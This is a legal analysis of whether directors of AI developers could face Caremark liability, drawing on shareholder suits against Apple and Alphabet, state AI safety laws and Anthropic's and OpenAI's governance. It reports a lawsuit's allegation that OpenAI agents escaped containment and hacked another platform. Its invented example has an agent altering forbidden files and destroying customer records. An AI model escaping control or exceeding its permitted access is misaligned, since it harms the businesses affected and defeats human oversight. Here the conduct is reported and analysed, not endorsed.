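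The law firm Bottini & Bottini filed the fifth suit, *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint* (2026), in federal court in California on August 14 for Apple shareholder Phil Rosen. It alleges that Apple trained language models on Books3, a collection of about 196,640 pirated books, and a video model on clips taken from YouTube without permission. Apple also allegedly violated an Illinois privacy law by extracting voiceprints from recordings of people who had not consented. Rosen claims that the directors breached their duties, wasted company money and misled shareholders in the annual statements sent out before votes. The alleged waste includes about $45 billion that Apple spent buying back its own shares at allegedly inflated prices.

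The complaint describes a "tidal wave of litigation" against AI developers as "blazing red flags" for Apple's board. Under the conditions in the 2026 Boeing ruling, these suits are weak warnings. A suit against another company alerts directors to a legal danger, but they must also know that their own company is doing the same thing. Two copyright class actions did name Apple, the first in September 2025. They could have put the board on notice from then, but not while Apple was training the earlier models.

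The complaint also offers little evidence of what the directors knew. It lists only public sources, such as company filings and press reports, and repeatedly alleges that the directors "knew, or should have known" of the infringement. It also quotes Apple's own statements that the board received regular updates on AI and that its audit committee heard regularly about privacy, which would make it difficult to claim that the board had no oversight system. Some of the drafting is careless. The complaint refers to eleven directors but names eight, and it attributes a $1.5 billion settlement to a music publishers' case, although the AI developer Anthropic reached that settlement with book authors.

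Apple is a California corporation, and the complaint relies on California law. Under the provisions it quotes, a company cannot shield directors from damages for recklessly disregarding a serious risk they should have known about. Delaware's bad faith standard is harder to meet, so even if Rosen won against Apple's board, the result would have little bearing on the liability of directors of Delaware companies.

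His second suit, *Rosen v. Pichai*, may be more informative on that point because Alphabet, Google's parent, was incorporated in Delaware. Rosen filed it with the same law firm in the same federal court on November 11, 2026. According to *Alphabet investor sues Pichai and 12 others over Google's AI training data* (Rijo, 2026), the complaint names ten directors, including chief executive Sundar Pichai and founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin, and three other executives. Rosen alleges that they let Google build AI on pirated books, scraped images, copied music and recorded voices while telling investors that the work was "responsible AI". He claims breach of fiduciary duty, unjust enrichment and misleading annual statements, and objects to $169.6 billion in share buybacks.

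Bot Mutiny's *Alphabet Shareholder Sues Pichai, Page, Brin and Board Over AI Training* (2026) reports that the complaint cites copyright suits against Google going back to July 2023. Those suits are better warnings to the board than suits against competitors, since they concern Google's own alleged conduct. But an accusation is not a known violation, and courts are still working out when training on copyrighted material is legal. By November 29 Alphabet had not responded to the shareholder suit, which Rijo describes as untested in court. The Apple case is only three months older.

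Both of Rosen's suits combine oversight claims with claims about misleading statements, which may be easier to sustain. In the Apple case, the misleading-statement claim rests expressly on negligence alone. If it survived while the oversight claim failed, the result would resemble the 2024 Boeing ruling, in which the federal court in Virginia kept the disclosure claims and dismissed the oversight claims.

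### Suits over harm from AI products

The suits against Apple's and Alphabet's leaders concern copyright, privacy and disclosure, and neither seeks to recover losses from a physical accident. Other plaintiffs have sued over dangerous behavior by AI. In November 2026, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in a California state court. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that in July hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents escaped the environments meant to contain them and hacked another company's online platform, and that OpenAI took days to notice.

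The groups are suing the companies under a California law against unfair business practices, and they want court orders rather than damages from directors, so this is not a derivative suit.

In June 2026, lawyers at the firm Akerman wrote in Law360's *Operational AI Washing* that Delaware courts had still issued no final decisions applying *Caremark* to failures of AI governance. The 2026 Boeing ruling, two months later, concerned airplane manufacturing, so it did not change that.

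## The argument that directors of AI developers face the same liability

No Delaware court has yet decided whether directors can owe damages for failing to oversee the safety of AI. The case for liability is therefore an argument by analogy from rulings about other industries:

1. Safety is as central to an AI developer, a company that builds AI models, as it was to Boeing, so it is mission critical.
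2. The board must therefore make a good-faith effort to set up its own system for overseeing safety.
3. Directors who know they have made no such effort, or who knowingly ignore the warnings they receive, act in bad faith.
4. Those directors must repay the company for the losses that result.

Much of this argument rests on settled law. If AI safety is mission critical, under *Marchand* the board must oversee it, and under *Stone* a knowing failure to do so breaches the duty of loyalty. The harder questions are whether AI safety is mission critical, what directors knew, and whether the company itself suffered a loss.

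### Who makes the argument

Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* comes closest to arguing that directors of AI developers face the same liability. It concerns recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system changes the code or training methods that produce its later versions, with little human review. The post argues that boards of companies deploying such systems already risk Caremark claims, though it concedes that no court has said so. It relies mainly on *Marchand*, citing the 2021 Boeing ruling in support, and concludes that directors could be liable for design choices that leave a system impossible to monitor. This goes further than the Boeing ruling, in which Vice Chancellor Zurn faulted the board's committees and reports, not the engineers' designs. The post also covers companies that only use AI, and suggests that a logistics firm whose software rewrites itself overnight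 might make a clearer test case than a leading AI laboratory.

The Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics also applies the argument to companies whose whole business is AI. It groups the Boeing ruling with cases about breaches of binding law. The SolarWinds judge left open the possibility that directors could be liable in an extreme case even when no such law covers the danger, and the Center suggests that some uses of AI could be such a case.

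Katten lawyers Eichenberger, Rotenberg and Sabatier rely most directly on the 2021 Boeing ruling. Their paper *Artificial Intelligence* discusses companies for which AI is a meaningful part of the business, a description that fits developers. They say the ruling gives "at least a partial answer" to how courts would treat AI dangers that are more than business risks.

Most other writers focus on companies that use AI. *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, by the law professor Pierluigi Matera on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, cites both *Marchand* and Boeing but is mainly about companies that use AI to screen transactions or complaints before anything reaches the board. Matera accepts that AI can be mission critical and insists that the bad-faith standard stays the same. Law firms, which sell advice about this danger, are often less restrained. MoFo's *Red Flags Everywhere!*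 applies Boeing to companies that use AI and advertises the firm's own event on the subject. Akin Gump's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* suggests that even well-governed companies may lack the minimum reporting systems.

Some scholars would rather change the law. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) studied OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and proposed a statute requiring AI startups to have a board-level safety committee. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) proposed that courts apply a new "social business judgment standard" when reviewing how AI companies' boards make safety decisions. Both proposals would be less necessary if Caremark claims already put strong pressure on these boards.

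### Whether AI safety is mission critical

Safety is plausibly mission critical for a company that mainly sells AI models. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, states that the company's public benefit purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI, so its directors could hardly describe safety as a side issue. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) also reads the filing as placing recursive self-improvement at the core of the business plan, which is the situation the Stanford post raises concerns about.

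The argument is harder to make for a company like Alphabet or Microsoft, which has many other products. According to the Stanford post, however, a fault in an AI system underlying all of a company's products could damage them all at once. Delaware precedent also supports applying the argument to such companies. In *Teamsters v. Chou* (2020), the Court of Chancery allowed a claim to proceed against directors of the drug distributor AmerisourceBergen over one subsidiary's illegal repackaging of cancer drugs. The penalties totaled $885 million.

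Another objection is that Delaware courts have not automatically treated software as mission-critical. The 737 MAX case involved software, but a fault in that software, MCAS, could kill everyone on board, and a federal agency had to approve the plane.

The breadth of the term "AI safety" may be a bigger problem for the argument than either objection. It can mean preventing a model from helping to make weapons, damaging customers' computers, harming vulnerable users or escaping its developer's control. A board might watch one of these dangers closely and never discuss another. Shareholders would then argue that the board had no system for overseeing the neglected danger, and directors would answer that their safety oversight was merely imperfect. Delaware judges usually dismiss complaints about imperfect systems.

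### Whether state laws now supply the legal duties

Boeing and the ice cream maker in *Marchand* both worked under detailed federal safety rules. AI developers faced no comparable rules when the Katten lawyers wrote, but three states have since passed laws for the largest developers.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 1, 2027, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar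 on Frontier AI* (2026).

California's SB 53 is still far less strict than aviation regulation. The FAA had to certify the 737 MAX before airlines could fly it, and it could ground the fleet. California does not approve AI models before release, and developers largely write the standards they must then follow. SB 53 also defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A chatbot that endangers its users one at a time would usually fall outside that definition.

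Within those limits, the California law could help shareholders considerably. A director who learns that the company is not following its published framework knows of a breach of law, not just a business risk, a distinction that the 2026 Boeing ruling treats as important. SB 53 also requires large developers to let employees report dangers anonymously and to share those reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. At Boeing, employees' complaints never reached the board. Directors of an AI developer who received such reports could not easily plead ignorance, and if they received none, they would be missing information that the law entitles them to.

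A breach of SB 53 would not be enough on its own to make directors liable. Stanford Law School's post advises shareholders to treat a breach as one fact among several, and says directors have a bad-faith problem if they knew about the law and ignored it, but not if their lawyers never told them about it. That distinction works for a red-flags claim, but under *Marchand* directors can also act in bad faith by making no effort to ensure that anyone tells them. After the 2021 Boeing ruling, a board also could not defend itself simply by showing that managers had published a framework.

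### When harm to the public becomes a loss to the company

Shareholders can recover only the company's own losses. If an AI system damages a hospital's records, the developer loses money only if it pays compensation or fines, loses customers, or has to withdraw and repair the product. Boeing suffered all these kinds of loss. A developer might avoid most of these losses if victims cannot trace the harm to its model or courts decide that it owes the victims nothing.

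*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) reports that California sued the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, on November 16, 2026. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety. The suit followed several alleged cyberattacks involving OpenAI's models. If the pending case results in OpenAI's business having to pay money, its shareholders could sue its directors over the loss, but they would have to show that the directors acted in bad faith and that this caused the loss.

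A suit against directors could not pay for much of the damage from the largest disasters. The Boeing settlement covered only about one percent of the company's losses, and an AI catastrophe could cost outsiders more than the developer is worth. The prospect of a suit might still make directors more careful.

### What executives' warnings prove

Leaders of AI companies often describe their technology as dangerous. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* notes that Anthropic's filing has more than 90 pages of risk disclosures, which mention "existential risks to humanity". Directors would have trouble claiming they did not know of such dangers, because federal law requires a majority of the board to sign a registration statement.

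Knowing about a danger is different from knowingly failing to oversee it. Companies list risks in these filings partly to protect themselves from investors' lawsuits, and a careful board would disclose the same dangers as a negligent one. Mowshowitz criticizes Anthropic's filing for downplaying the danger. The statements that hurt Boeing's directors were about what the board had done, such as the claim that it had met within 24 hours of the second crash. If an AI company told the public that its board reviewed every major release and the minutes showed otherwise, the contradiction would be much better evidence than a general warning.

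Past accidents are similarly limited as evidence of bad faith. Blycha and colleagues argue that, because incidents of AI agents exceeding their instructions have been published, a company using agents "knows or ought to know" that such harm can occur. That is the standard for negligence, and meeting it is not enough to show bad faith.

A record showing that directors were warned by advisers that particular design decisions would make a system impossible to monitor, and went ahead without adequate controls, would be more damaging evidence, according to the Stanford post. The post also recommends that companies' lawyers present AI safety to the board as a legal and safety obligation, because the more directors treat it as a matter of efficiency, the more the case resembles SolarWinds. This creates an awkward incentive for lawyers, since following the advice helps the board take safety seriously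 but also creates the documents that shareholders would need if the board then did nothing.

In *Algorithmic Oversight*, Matera discusses another kind of warning: signs that a monitoring system is itself failing, such as a steady rate of alerts while complaints from employees increase. Even when no alert appears, directors can consciously ignore evidence that the alerts are unreliable. This matters for developers that use AI to monitor other AI.

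### Who could bring the suit

Anthropic and OpenAI Group, which runs OpenAI's business, are both Delaware corporations. SpaceX, which also develops AI, moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024. A Texas law passed in 2025 lets many companies require shareholders to own as much as 3 percent of the stock before bringing a derivative suit.

Anthropic and OpenAI Group are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Experts quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) think this gives Anthropic wide leeway. Delaware's statute protects directors who make an informed and disinterested decision about the balance, unless no sensible person would approve it. A board that delayed a profitable launch to make it safer would therefore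 be well protected, but the statute wouldn't protect a board that never considered safety, because that board would not have made a decision about the balance.

Shareholders of a listed company can sue to enforce the balancing duty only if they together own at least 2 percent of its stock or $2 million worth, whichever is less. That threshold does not apply to an ordinary Caremark claim, though directors might argue that a complaint about safety is actually a claim to enforce the balancing duty.

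OpenAI Group's directors must also disregard investors' interests entirely on safety and security matters, according to *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026). Investors could not easily complain that the board had been too cautious. They could still try to recover the company's losses if the board had neglected safety in bad faith, but no court has considered how this rule fits with directors' duty of good faith.

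Section 327 of Delaware's corporation law also requires a shareholder who brings a derivative suit to have owned stock at the time of the alleged wrong, or to have received it later by operation of law, as an heir does. The plaintiff must generally keep the stock while the suit continues. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026. If the board had mishandled a launch the previous summer, someone who first bought shares that day could not sue over it, but an employee or early investor who owned shares that summer could. New shareholders could sue over later failures.

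Anthropic's founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, but other shareholders can still sue if at least half of the board is too compromised to decide about the lawsuit. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, fills four of the board's seven seats. With every seat filled, shareholders would have to disqualify four directors, including at least one chosen by the trust. If a seat were empty, three would be enough. One of the trust's seats was vacant in October 2026, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026).

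The trust has separate rules. Outside shareholders can enforce the trust agreement only if they have held at least 10 percent of certain voting shares for a year, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026). Sharma notes that this requirement does not limit every other remedy they have.

### Safety oversight at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's filing describes a board safety and risk committee that helps oversee the safety and security of its models. Before each release, a company team studies whether the model could assist cyberattackers. Under a separate policy, the chief executive and another officer decide whether risk assessments and the resulting plans are adequate. The board and the trust must approve a risk report that relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's systems add little to the danger other companies already create.

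At OpenAI, an internal group assesses models and recommends safeguards, and the chief executive or a designee decides whether a model is safe enough to release. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that the company's Safety and Security Committee can overrule that decision. A 2025 agreement with California's attorney general lets the committee halt a release even when the model meets OpenAI's safety thresholds.

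The safety committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, however, not to the board of OpenAI Group. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the Foundation's board. A shareholder of OpenAI Group might argue that the company's own directors had no safety committee. The directors could reply that most of them also sit on the Foundation's board and learn about safety there. That defense would be stronger if OpenAI Group's minutes showed that its directors received this information.

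These arrangements would make it difficult to claim that either company had no oversight system. The Harvard Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence* suggests that the two companies' structures may be poorly equipped to ensure safety, but a no-system claim depends on whether directors made a good-faith effort. The law professor Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that "it's really hard to know how well a company is governed". The public cannot see how often the committees meet, what managers tell them or how they respond, and both Boeing rulings depended on records of that kind.

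### An invented example

Suppose a Delaware company sells an AI agent that operates its customers' computers. After a new version launches, the agent changes files it isn't allowed to change and destroys records at dozens of businesses. The company pays $2 billion in compensation. It has ten directors, six of whom were in office before the launch, and its charter protects them from damages for mere carelessness. A shareholder who has owned stock throughout sues the directors.

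In Version A, no committee or report covers safety, so this board looks like Boeing's before the crashes. If the judge accepts that safety is mission critical, the 2021 ruling supports an inference that the directors knew they had no oversight system. The four newer directors are not responsible for what happened before they joined, but the other six are a majority of the board, so the shareholder can probably sue without asking the board first.

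If one of the six had repeatedly pressed for safety reports, the remaining five would still be half of the board. If two had, only four would remain, and the shareholder would need to show that another director was too close to one of those four to be impartial.

The 2026 ruling gives this board little help because it did not involve a no-system claim. The directors' better argument, based on SolarWinds, is that a faulty product is a business risk. It would be weaker if the company had also broken a safety law. Even if the claim survived, the shareholder would have to prove at trial that proper oversight would have prevented the launch or reduced the damage.

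In **Version B**, a committee receives quarterly reports of a recurring fault and tracks repairs. The reports show that the agent sometimes changes files it should leave alone, and that several repairs have only partly worked. A claim that the board had no oversight system would almost certainly fail, because this board has the committee and regular reports that Boeing's board lacked before the crashes. The Lion Air crash is also a poor comparison, since the fault has not yet caused a disaster.

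Under the 2026 ruling, the red-flags claim would probably fail as well. The close connection between the fault and the later harm helps the shareholder. But Boeing's directors also knew about a persistent problem with false certifications that managers had not fixed, and Zurn dismissed the claim because managers were still working on the problem.

Different reports could change the result. Suppose the committee had approved the launch after learning from them that the fault breached the company's published safety framework, that managers had stopped trying to repair it and that engineers wanted to delay the launch. Those facts would support a finding of bad faith against the committee's members. But if the committee had three members and never passed the reports on, only three of the ten directors would have known, and the shareholder would need two more compromised directors to take control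 of the claim.
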